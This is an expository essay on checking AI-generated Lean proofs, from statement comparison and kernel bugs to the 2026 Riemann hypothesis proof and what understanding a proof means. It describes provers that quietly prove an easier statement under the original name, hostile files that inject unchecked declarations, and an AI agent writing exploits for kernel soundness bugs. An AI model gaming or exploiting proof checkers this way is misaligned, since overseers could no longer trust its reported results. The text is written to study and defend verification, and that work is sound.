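If the axiom list is clean, the auditor can skip the lemmas and read only the main theorem's statement and the definitions behind it, which is far less work than reading the whole proof. The kernel accepts a proof only if the hypotheses of every lemma it uses are proved at the point of use. A badly stated lemma may therefore be useless, as the one about the one-dimensional space was, but it cannot make a correctly stated main theorem wrong. Reading the definitions still takes expertise, and a theorem in a new area may depend on many of them.

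### Comparing a proof with a fixed statement

A theorem can also be meaningful but not the one we wanted. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in the same DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that had all passed their axiom filters. They compared each formal problem with its original version, using a language model that measures how close two texts are in meaning. By this measure, 15.2% of the items in the miniF2F test set did not match. That is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that another project, ReForm, obtained from expert annotators. However, the two methods may have picked out different problems, and a similarity score can easily be wrong when a single condition is missing.

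If the prover writes the statement itself, it may also prove something easier and keep the original name. To guard against this, someone first writes the statement in a separate file, usually with `sorry` in place of the proof. The prover then submits a second file, and a program checks that it proves that exact statement. This would catch the version of `swap_and` that proved that p and q implies p and q.

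Comparator (from the organization that develops Lean), SafeVerify, and AXLE's `verify_proof` command all do this, and they also check axioms. Comparator and SafeVerify run every declaration through the kernel again. AXLE skips that step to save time, and assumes that everything in the file reached Lean's table of declarations through the kernel. A hostile author can break this assumption, because a Lean file can contain a program that runs while Lean processes the file and puts an unchecked declaration directly into the table.

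Xin and colleagues compared the three tools on 1,000 requests from AXLE's users:

| Tool | Median time | Requests with a verdict within 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 0.97 seconds | 100% |
| SafeVerify | 10.1 seconds | 99.9% |
| Comparator | 95.7 seconds | 93.8% |

AXLE and Comparator agreed on all 938 requests for which both reached a verdict. AXLE and SafeVerify disagreed on seven out of 999, all because of how Lean names private helper results, not because a proof was wrong. So on ordinary requests, AXLE was as reliable as the slower tools. But none of the 1,000 requests was an attack that got past AXLE, so the comparison doesn't measure how often someone trying to cheat would succeed. Xin and colleagues say such attacks can be built deliberately, and recommend the slower tools for code from untrusted sources.

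All these tools take the fixed statement as given. If it mistranslates the problem, they will still accept a correct proof of the mistranslated version.

### The theorem in Lean and the claim in the paper

For research results, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the statement proved in Lean, the theorem in the published manuscript, and the achievement advertised in the announcement. They examined the record of human checks on ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August 2026. An internal AI model produced the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized the results. According to the project's records, none of the ten main Lean proofs contained a `sorry`.

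The record consists of 18 assessments, with one to three for each result. None identifies a confirmed, substantive error in a main result. That is reassuring, but the assessments vary a lot in depth, and Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed a project they had contributed to.

The eighth result, an inequality about volumes, has the weakest support. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because the manuscript compresses several steps of analysis too much for anyone to check them independently. Neither found a false step. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the human verification as incomplete, although the Lean proof is complete. The reviewers were checking the manuscript's argument, and a Lean proof of the conclusion doesn't supply the missing steps.

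The reviewers accepted the proofs of the fifth result, which concerns how hard it is to compute a quantity called the permanent, but they wanted a more careful account of what was new. Formal checks don't test for novelty, and in this case the general techniques already existed and the new part was their application to the permanent.

The fourth result concerns Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is that, for a certain class of groups, an algebra built from a group is enough to identify the group. OpenAI's theorem supplies an infinite family of different groups with the same algebra. A mathematician named Zhou, working separately and with help from another AI model, found a pair of such groups. One pair is enough to refute the conjecture, so Zhou's work supports the refutation, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family.

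People who compare statements also make mistakes. An early review of the sixth result, on quantum games, reported that a formula used the symbol for success where it should have used the one for failure. The manuscript marked failure with a bar over the symbol, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was correct for the extracted text, and the reviewers withdrew it once they looked at the manuscript.

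A month later, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found a mismatch inside a proof. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claimed to have solved a famous question about the equations of fluid motion by showing that a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. The company also released a Lean formalization, which Hansen's team compared with the paper in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026).

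They found that the Lean version often places stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper. Their main example is an estimate in Lemma 8.6, where the paper claims more than the Lean code proves.

A lemma with stronger conditions is a weaker result because it covers fewer cases. Suppose a paper states a lemma for every function whose slope always lies between −1 and 1, but the Lean version also requires the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes, to lie between −1 and 1. The function sin(10x)/10 has slope cos(10x), so the paper's lemma covers it. But its second derivative is −10 sin(10x), which gets as large as 10, so the Lean lemma doesn't cover it. The Lean proof could therefore be correct even if the paper's lemma were false for this function.

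The difference does not necessarily affect the main theorem, because the Lean proof may use the lemma only for functions that satisfy the stronger conditions. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), in the Hindustan Times, reports that Hansen himself thinks the Lean code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

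If OpenAI is right, the Lean code supports the theorem but does not certify the paper's proof. Mathematicians who want to understand the result will read the paper, so they will be reading a proof that no kernel has checked. Comparator can't show whether the two proofs match, because it compares only the statements it is given, and quite different proofs can end in the same theorem.

To close this gap, someone has to compare the two versions lemma by lemma. The MIP* = RE project did so from the start. It kept a "blueprint", which links each claim in the paper to its counterpart in Lean, and a file of 25 notes covering every disagreement. Some notes led the team to repair the Lean version, and others to correct the paper. For example, the published proof had left out an error term that a result it cites requires. Keeping such a record takes work, but it lets readers of the paper see which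 steps the formal proof supports.

### Faults in the checker

All of this assumes that the kernel applies the rules of the logic correctly. In July 2026 it turned out that Lean's did not.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if we repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, we get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture.

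On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, had a clean axiom list, and passed a roughly week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had happened in a postmortem that skybrian quotes at length in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The fault was a missing check in Lean's kernel. Lean lets users define a new type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for instance, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. When a type refers to itself inside another type, as the tree does inside a list, the kernel builds a helper type. In certain unusual cases, the kernel dropped part of the definition at this step without checking it, so a definition that broke the rules could get through and lead to a proof of a contradiction.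 According to de Moura, the mistake was in the program, not in the logic it implements.

An axiom filter could not have flagged the proof, because the proof contained no extra assumption. The fault was an invalid step that the kernel had wrongly accepted. Once a contradiction is available, the Collatz conjecture can be either proved or disproved in one line.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix, and the developers released corrected versions of Lean.

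Nobody was likely to trigger the bug by accident, because ordinary definitions first pass through other parts of Lean, which would have caught the mistake. To reach the bug, a file had to contain a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. But the usual precautions against dishonest files did not stop a deliberate exploit. Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 warn that the exploit worked even with Comparator, which relies on the same kernel.

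Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote from scratch in another language, Rust, did carry out the check that Lean's kernel omitted, but it had an unrelated bug. The older version of nanoda failed to check a name in a different kind of expression, and the disproof exploited this too. Someone else had reported that bug, and nanoda already had a fix a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report on nanoda.

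A second checker is still useful. The proof needed two separate bugs to fool both checkers, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have found bugs of this kind in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, not only in Lean.

Over the next few weeks, Lean's developers and outside researchers examined its kernel, often with AI models, and found more bugs. Two of the kernel bugs listed in Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.0, including the Collatz bug, allowed false proofs to pass Comparator. Version 4.33.1, released eleven days later, made further repairs. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, had used the company's internal models to find one of the bugs, and an AI agent then produced two different exploits for it.

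The developers' notes record how other checkers fared. The table includes lean4lean, a checker written in Lean's own language:

| Fault | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a definition escaped checking (the Collatz case) | Did not have this bug, but an older version accepted the disproof because of another | Had the same bug |
| Kernel misjudged whether something was a proposition | Accepted the false proof | Probably did not have the bug |
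| Kernel's answer to whether two expressions were equal depended on earlier questions | Rejected both exploits | Not reported |
| Memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | Not affected | Not reported |

All entries except those for the Collatz case come from Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.33.1. If the developers are right about lean4lean, the current version of at least one of the two checkers would have rejected the bad proof for each fault. But neither checker alone would have rejected all the bad proofs.

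A second checker is more useful the more independent it is. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its author had copied that part of the design from the official kernel. Even separately written programs can use the same outside code. Lean, for example, uses a library called GMP to calculate with very large numbers, and older versions of GMP can give wrong results in rare cases. A checker that also uses GMP might repeat the error, but one that doesn't will catch it.

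A separate checker can also filter axioms. Nanoda lets the user configure which axioms to allow, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*. The user then needn't rely on Lean's own report of what a proof assumes.

### Proving that a checker is correct

Instead of adding more checkers, we could try to prove that one of them works, which is one aim of lean4lean. Because it is written in Lean, people can state and prove theorems about it in Lean. It can check all of Mathlib and runs 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. So far its developers have proved only parts of it correct, which is how it could still contain the Collatz bug.

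Even a complete proof would show only that the checker follows the rules of Lean's logic as written. If the written rules contain a mistake, the checker could follow them perfectly and still accept false theorems.

Ruling this out would also require a proof that the rules never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that Lean can't prove this about its own full logic, unless that logic is inconsistent. The proof has to assume something that goes beyond Lean, such as the existence of certain extremely large infinite sets. In Rocq, the MetaRocq project has a checker with a correctness proof, which takes as an axiom that every well-formed calculation in Rocq's logic eventually finishes. An auditor who ran `Print Assumptions` on the correctness theorem would see that axiom listed.

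If Lean's kernel checks the proof that lean4lean is sound, a bug in the kernel could let a faulty proof through. As with any other theorem, an independent checker makes this less likely.

Finally, a proof about a program's source code doesn't cover the compiler that translates it or the computer that runs it. The memory fault in the table, for example, came from Lean's runtime, the supporting code that manages memory for every program written in Lean. An attacker could have used it to prove a contradiction. Proving lean4lean's source code correct would not have removed the fault, since lean4lean uses the same runtime. Nanoda has no correctness proof, but the fault didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime.

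## What did checking the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis establish?

The Riemann zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … for complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, and it has a standard extension to every other s except 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that every s where the function equals zero is either one of the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6, … or a number with real part 1/2.

If the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that thousands of published results assume the hypothesis.

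On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, but no paper. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. The proof that Bessis had imagined was two million lines long. Volunteers who unpacked the archive found around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments.

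In his note, quoted by Mint (2026), Alpöge says that he chose the direction and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The argument derives from a method that settled an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields. That method relies on polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. According to Maier's summary of the note, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this repeated vanishing with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. According to the note, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November.

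One of the archive's five main theorems is the Riemann hypothesis. The other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and determine how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Alpöge calls this extension the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, although mathematicians often use that name for a claim about much broader families of functions.

### The statement

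In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London set out four questions to ask about any result claimed to have been checked in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as the criteria for their joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which appeared the day after the release.

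Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the intended one. He gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false in Lean: for all whole numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, a^n + b^n is different from c^n. Lean counts 0 as a whole number, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

Alpöge did not have to write a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib already had one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it. The main theorem in the archive is `riemannHypothesis : RiemannHypothesis`. Mathlib defines the second name as a claim about every complex number s that meets three conditions:

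- The zeta function is zero at s, written `riemannZeta s = 0`.
- s is not a trivial zero. The code for this, `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`, rules out −2, −4, −6 and so on. (Since n can be 0, the list begins at −2.)
- s is not 1, where the zeta function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to give it one.

The claim is that the real part of any such s, which Lean calls `s.re`, equals 1/2.

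This is the Riemann hypothesis as mathematicians understand it. The theorem adds no further conditions, so the hard step can't be hidden in one, where a list of axioms wouldn't show it.

Few research results are so easy to check in this respect. People currently need more than 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean, according to the Xena post. About 5,600 lines of definitions matter for the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom says it has formalized. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these definitions carefully.

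The short definition does depend on `riemannZeta`, which has a longer definition of its own. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it, and there is also a way around it. Robin's inequality says that for every whole number n above 5,040, the divisors of n add up to less than

e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is a constant, about 1.781. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, and the bound is about 39,877. The inequality doesn't mention complex numbers or the zeta function, but it is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

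Lean users combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to prove Robin's inequality. Maier reports that the result passed a full run of Comparator, the tool that compares a proof with a fixed statement. A reader who distrusts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can therefore check the much simpler statement of the inequality instead, then use the published equivalence to infer the Riemann hypothesis.

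The same step shows how mathematicians can use a proof they don't understand. In Lean, a proof that the hypothesis implies some result is a function that takes a proof of the hypothesis as input, and anyone can now give it Alpöge's. Papers that assume the hypothesis no longer need the assumption, which is roughly the benefit Rodriguez Caballero expected in 2018.

### Compiling the files and listing the axioms

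Buzzard's second question is whether the code compiles. Checking this for a very large proof takes an unusually powerful computer. Anthropic had earlier asked him to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and it gave him temporary access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

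The most detailed public record of checking the Riemann proof is *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files without errors on the day of the release, using Lean 4.33.1, which included the summer's kernel repairs. He also found that the 8,322 compiled Mathlib files in his build were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones. This comparison would have exposed an altered Mathlib, such as one that redefined the zeta function to make the proof easier.

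Sutherland then ran `#print axioms` on the five main theorems. Lean printed the three standard axioms and nothing else.

Because the five theorems depend only on these three axioms, none of the lemmas behind them has a `sorry` in it, and nobody declared the hypothesis, or some other famous conjecture, as an axiom and then argued from it. If the argument needs a theorem from the research literature that Mathlib lacks, the archive must contain a proof of it, which is probably one reason the archive is so long.

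The list also shows that no step relies on the output of compiled code. Some files contain heavy calculations, but the command `decide +kernel` runs them in the kernel, so they add no axioms to the list. In five of these files, lean4lean, one of the independent checkers, reached its default limit on the number of steps, but it accepted all five once Sutherland raised the limit.

The axiom list showed only whether the proof relied on an undeclared assumption. Lean prints the same three axiom names for the toy program `nextOdd`, and it could have printed them for a half-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

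### Checking an exported copy

The other two questions are whether the code proves the right statement and whether the proof is valid. To answer the first, volunteers wrote a separate file that states the theorems and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second, independent tool both confirmed that the archive proves exactly those statements.

For the second, Lean exported the finished proof objects to a single file of about 62 gigabytes. The file is inert, which means that no code hidden in Alpöge's archive can run while a checker reads it. A checker could still have a bug that lets a bad proof through, as Lean's kernel did in July. Maier adds that some of the code uses tactics that skip Lean's usual preliminary checks, which leaves the kernel as the only safeguard. It was therefore important to use several checkers:

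| Checker | What it accepted | Published proof that the checker is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Every file, one at a time | No |
| lean4lean | Every file, one at a time | Only in part |
| nanoda | The full export | No |
| con-leche | The full export | Yes |
| con-ron | The full export | Yes |

On large machines at MIT, nanoda took just under 28 minutes and con-leche took a little over three minutes. On the first day, the copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not process the export because they did not support one kind of definition in it, so they neither accepted nor rejected the proof. A newer version of con-leche accepted the proof that evening, and the joint statement the next day listed con-ron among the programs that had checked it.

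Con-leche and con-ron were only weeks old, but they had correctness proofs, and De Moura (2026) explains what these guarantee in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Everything that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning that it can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such model, so con-leche can't accept a proof of one unless set theory is itself inconsistent. The guarantee covers Lean's logic as well as the checker's code, so it also addresses the suspicion that the logic had a flaw.

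It doesn't cover the compiler and runtime that turn con-leche into a working program. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into Rust with a proof that it follows the same algorithm, addresses the risk of a fault there, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in the compilers of both languages.

The joint statement refers only to these two when it mentions checkers that cannot accept a false proof. Nanoda has not been proved to have this property. For lean4lean, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner 2026) reports only rumors, as of 3 December, that an AI-written proof of it is complete but unpublished.

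Claude was involved in both the proof and its checking, which may make some readers suspicious. Anthropic's model helped to find the Riemann proof. It also wrote con-leche and its correctness proof, under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Rubinstein describes his separate check in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

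This would be a serious problem if the verdict rested on con-leche or on one person's report, but the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean all existed before con-leche and reached the same verdict. Dozens of people also built the archive themselves and obtained exactly the same export file, and one of these builds ran in a sandbox without network access. So the file that the checkers accepted does come from the code that Alpöge published. Sutherland's page has the export and instructions for checking it, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the test. Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI system try to exploit a bug in Lean to avoid proving a theorem unless somebody had asked it to.

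The records disagree about whether Lean's official kernel had checked the exported file by 21 November. The joint statement of that date lists it among the programs that had. According to Maier, the official kernel's runs on that file still hadn't produced a result on the morning of 22 November, and Comparator's run on the main proof hadn't finished either. The statement may refer to someone else's run.

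This matters little, because the official kernel had already accepted all 175,187 files one by one. The full Comparator run on Robin's inequality should also have covered the proof of the hypothesis, since the Lean proof of the inequality derives it from the hypothesis. Sutherland told *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here" is "approximately zero".

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at the same time. The proof would also have to trigger a bug in every checker, so this possibility is a very weak reason to doubt this particular proof.

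### Knowing that it is true without knowing why

Buzzard had written the questions that the proof passed. Afterwards he told The Register that "at the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

Alpöge was in much the same position. He wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered a "massive neighbourhood" of the mathematics around it, and that parts of the argument use methods outside his expertise. He knew the general strategy, the older method it came from and the idea that made it work. But he could not yet take another mathematician through the argument from beginning to end, and in Maier's judgment nobody else could either.

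Some mathematicians objected to this, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects several of their comments to the press. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof without fully understanding it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought that Alpöge should have prepared an intelligible account first. While these complaints concern how mathematicians should behave, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University criticized the proof itself, saying that mathematics is about asking why things are true and "this doesn't answer it at all".

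This case refutes the bold form of the audit argument, which treats knowing a proof's assumptions as understanding it. By the evening of 20 November, anyone who had read Sutherland's page knew exactly which axioms the Riemann proof assumed, but no one, including the man who released it, could explain why the conclusion followed. The case does support the modest form, since nobody had to read the proof's 17 million lines to find out which axioms it assumed.

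These remarks don't show that the proof is permanently unintelligible, because they come from the first days after its release, when hardly anyone had had time to study it. Other mathematicians were already working on explanations. Terence Tao of UCLA expected the proof to take time to digest, but noted that there was at least a human author to consult.

The proof's reputation for being unreadable also comes partly from its reported length. Alpöge's note mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, and many reports, including Mint's, repeated the figure. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he later said that it was a joke, that he finds very large numbers funny, and that he had deliberately made the text as long as he could. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the true length as 60,000 pages but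 cites no source, so it is safer not to rely on that figure either.

The proof's 17 million lines of Lean are a poor guide to how much mathematics it needs. Alpöge admitted that the code is "full of garbage" and expects most of it to be unnecessary. Ten days after the release, McBurnett pointed to a rewritten version of about 300,000 lines.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November (unwire.hk, *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題*, 2026). The prize rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide.

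## What does it take to understand a proof?

When mathematicians said in November 2026 that nobody understood the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they could have meant that nobody had followed all its steps, that nobody could grasp it as a whole, or that nobody could explain and reuse its ideas. One of these complaints can be fair when the others are not.

### Following every step

The least demanding answer is that we understand a proof when we can follow each of its steps. This fits a familiar picture of mathematics, and Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, quotes Mel Nathanson's version of it, in which each line of a proof is a simple consequence of earlier lines or of theorems already proved. By this standard, every formal proof is intelligible in principle, because the kernel accepts only steps that follow by fixed rules, which a person can learn.

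Proof assistants make individual steps easier to follow. In slides from 2026, de Moura argues that formal mathematics is easier to read than an ordinary typeset paper because the reader can click through to any definition.

"Intelligible in principle" could mean that each step can be followed by someone, perhaps a different person each time, or that one person can follow all the steps. Formal proofs guarantee only the first. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, consider the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which expands into hundreds of millions of elementary steps. They suppose that a reader gets through 1,000 steps an hour, a rate they consider generous. At 2,000 hours of reading a year, every hundred million steps would take 50 years.

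Even a reader who follows all the steps may not see why the conclusion holds. Take this identity:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Multiplying out both sides proves the identity. On the right, −2abcd and +2abcd cancel, leaving the same four terms as on the left. Anyone who knows school algebra can follow this. The calculation leaves no room for doubt, but it doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from.

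Someone who knows complex numbers can explain why (a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². The squared length of a + bi is a² + b², and when we multiply two complex numbers, their lengths multiply too. The right-hand side is the squared length of the product of a + bi and c + di. Unlike a reader who only multiplied out the brackets, a reader who sees this can also guess that a similar identity with sums of four squares might come from a number system with four components instead of two.

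In a passage Granville quotes, Aristotle required the starting points of a demonstration to be "explanatory of the conclusion" as well as true. Lean's three standard axioms don't explain the Riemann hypothesis in this sense.

### Taking in the proof as a whole

A more demanding answer is that a proof must be surveyable. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, call a proof surveyable if a rational agent can understand, review, grasp and verify it as a complete whole. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko made the idea prominent in a 1979 paper about the four color theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had proved in 1976 with the help of a computer.

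The strategy of their proof is easy to explain. Suppose that some maps need five colors, and choose one with as few countries as possible. Four colors are then enough for any map with fewer countries. Now suppose that our map contains a country with only three neighbors. Leave that country blank and color the rest of the map with four colors. The three neighbors use at most three of them, so there is a color left for the blank country. But then four colors are enough for the whole map, which contradicts our choice. So the smallest map that needs five colors cannot contain a country with three neighbors.

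Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries reducible if they can rule it out in roughly this way. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements, at least one of which would have to appear in the smallest map needing five colors. They then used a computer to show that every arrangement on the list is reducible, so no such map exists. Tanswell and Berg say the list has 1,482 arrangements and Yu and Jia say it has 1,936, probably because they are counting different versions of it. The calculation took over a thousand hours of computer time.

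Tymoczko's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof gives mathematicians a priori knowledge. They can survey it and see by reasoning alone that the theorem holds.
2. No mathematician has surveyed the whole proof of the four color theorem, and it is very unlikely that anyone ever will.
3. The proof has a gap, which a computer run fills. We trust the run because we have evidence that the program and the machine worked properly.
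4. So we know the theorem only a posteriori, with the help of something like an experiment, and its proof does not meet the traditional standard.

Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also contain calculations, and that readers who accept them rely on empirical evidence that people calculated correctly. If they are right, using a computer makes only a difference of degree, and people are probably worse than computers at routine calculation. Georges Gonthier's formalization of the proof in Coq addresses the worry about programming errors by having a general-purpose kernel check the whole argument, including the cases. Both replies give reasons to accept the theorem, but neither makes the proof surveyable.

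One can also deny that proofs have to be surveyable. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups, takes up thousands of pages by many mathematicians. No individual can survey it, yet mathematicians broadly accept it. Live Science's *Proof by intimidation* gives a smaller example, a paper with 20 authors who each understand only their own part.

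Tymoczko's defenders might answer that we should be wary of the classification as well. According to Tanswell and Berg, even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, but they trust it because they think experts could correct the errors without substantial new mathematics. That reason for trust depends on people who understand the parts well enough to repair them, so confidence in a machine proof that no one has read has to come from the checkers instead.

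Tanswell and Berg are not entirely convinced that 1,482 cases are beyond human patience, since the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. The comparison understates the work, because a single arrangement can require thousands of colorings. Someone who did work through every case by hand would have verified the whole proof, but might still have no idea why all the arrangements turned out to be reducible. Surveyability therefore combines two requirements, verifying a proof and grasping it, and a reader can meet the first without the second. Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2026 that nobody had found a conceptually elegant proof of the four color theorem, and that perhaps nobody ever would.

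### What someone who understands a proof can do

Jeremy Avigad, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, has defended a third answer, that understanding a proof means having certain abilities. Someone who understands a proof can summarize its idea, say where it uses each hypothesis, adapt its method and predict where the method fails.

An easier relative of the four color theorem, that six colors are enough for any flat map, has a short proof that illustrates these abilities. It relies on the known fact that every flat map has a country with at most five neighbors. We leave that country blank and color the rest. Its neighbors use at most five colors, so there is a sixth for the blank country. We color the rest the same way, leaving one more country blank each time until only six remain, which can each have their own color.

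Someone who understands this proof can do all of the following:

- They can summarize it: set aside a country with few neighbors and color it last.
- They can say where it matters that the map is flat. The proof uses this only to find a country with at most five neighbors.
- They can adapt it. On the surface of a doughnut, every map has a country with at most six neighbors, so the same argument shows that seven colors are enough there.
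- They can predict where it fails. It cannot show that five colors are enough for flat maps, because the five neighbors might already use all five.

A reader could check every line of the proof without having any of these four abilities, and someone else could have all four without having checked the fact about five neighbors.

The ability account allows for partial understanding. Mathematicians can summarize the strategy of Appel and Haken's proof, for example, but their only explanation of why every arrangement on the list is reducible is the calculation itself. The account also explains why mathematicians want more than confirmation that a theorem is true. In WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*, Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London says that once mathematicians understand the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they might use it to create new fields and make further conjectures.

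These abilities also help people judge whether an ordinary proof is correct. A reader who knows why a method works for flat maps will be suspicious if someone applies it unchanged to maps on a doughnut.

Not all philosophers accept this account. An essay in Boston Review lists two rivals, one that identifies understanding with rationally reconstructing the plan behind a proof, and another that identifies it with a relation to part of mathematics that typically involves unification, abstraction, visualization and mechanisms. Still, it is hard to say what further understanding somebody lacks if they can answer any number of new questions, such as what happens on a doughnut with two holes. A critic might object that abilities are only evidence of understanding, since a student could memorize the four answers above, but that student would struggle with new questions.

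### Is an unreadable proof a proof?

All three answers leave it open that a text could be a proof even if nobody understands it. Some philosophers deny that it could. In December 2026, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that proofs have a special place in mathematics because they give us reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can check a proof alone. To do this job, proofs have had to be intelligible and shareable, meaning that mathematicians can grasp them and communicate them to one another. A program can check a formal proof without anyone grasping it, so people who accept an unread one are relying on the program. The article's introduction sums up their proposed definition of a proof as something shareable and intelligible that, most importantly, gives people insight.

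The opposing view, which philosophers call the Standard View, is that an ordinary proof is correct only if someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, criticize this view and quote Avigad's 2021 formulation of it, that an informal statement is a theorem if and only if its formal counterpart has a formal derivation. By that standard, the Riemann hypothesis became a theorem with Alpöge's code, regardless of who can read it. This is compatible with Avigad's account of understanding, since whether a theorem has a proof and whether anyone understands the proof are separate questions.

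The phrase "in principle" is a problem for De Toffoli and Duede's definition. They acknowledge that mathematicians in practice trust one another about tools from outside their own fields, but say it is enough that one could check those tools in principle. Given enough time, though, one could also check each step of a formal proof. To exclude the Riemann proof and keep the classification of finite simple groups, they need a standard somewhere between what one reader can do in practice and what a reader with unlimited time could do. They might say that a community of experts has to be able to grasp the parts and explain them to one another. The Riemann proof could then become a proof once enough people had understood it, even if its code had not changed.

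The demand for insight is harder to defend. Tanswell and Berg point out that many traditional proofs may also fail to explain why their theorems are true. If insight were necessary, these would not be proofs either.

William Thurston's essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) makes a different claim, about what proofs are for, although it is often cited on the same side. As quoted in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Thurston wrote that mathematicians are not trying to meet a quota of theorems and proofs, and that they succeed if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". Someone who agrees with this can still call the 17 million lines a proof, though one that had not yet achieved much of what Thurston wanted.

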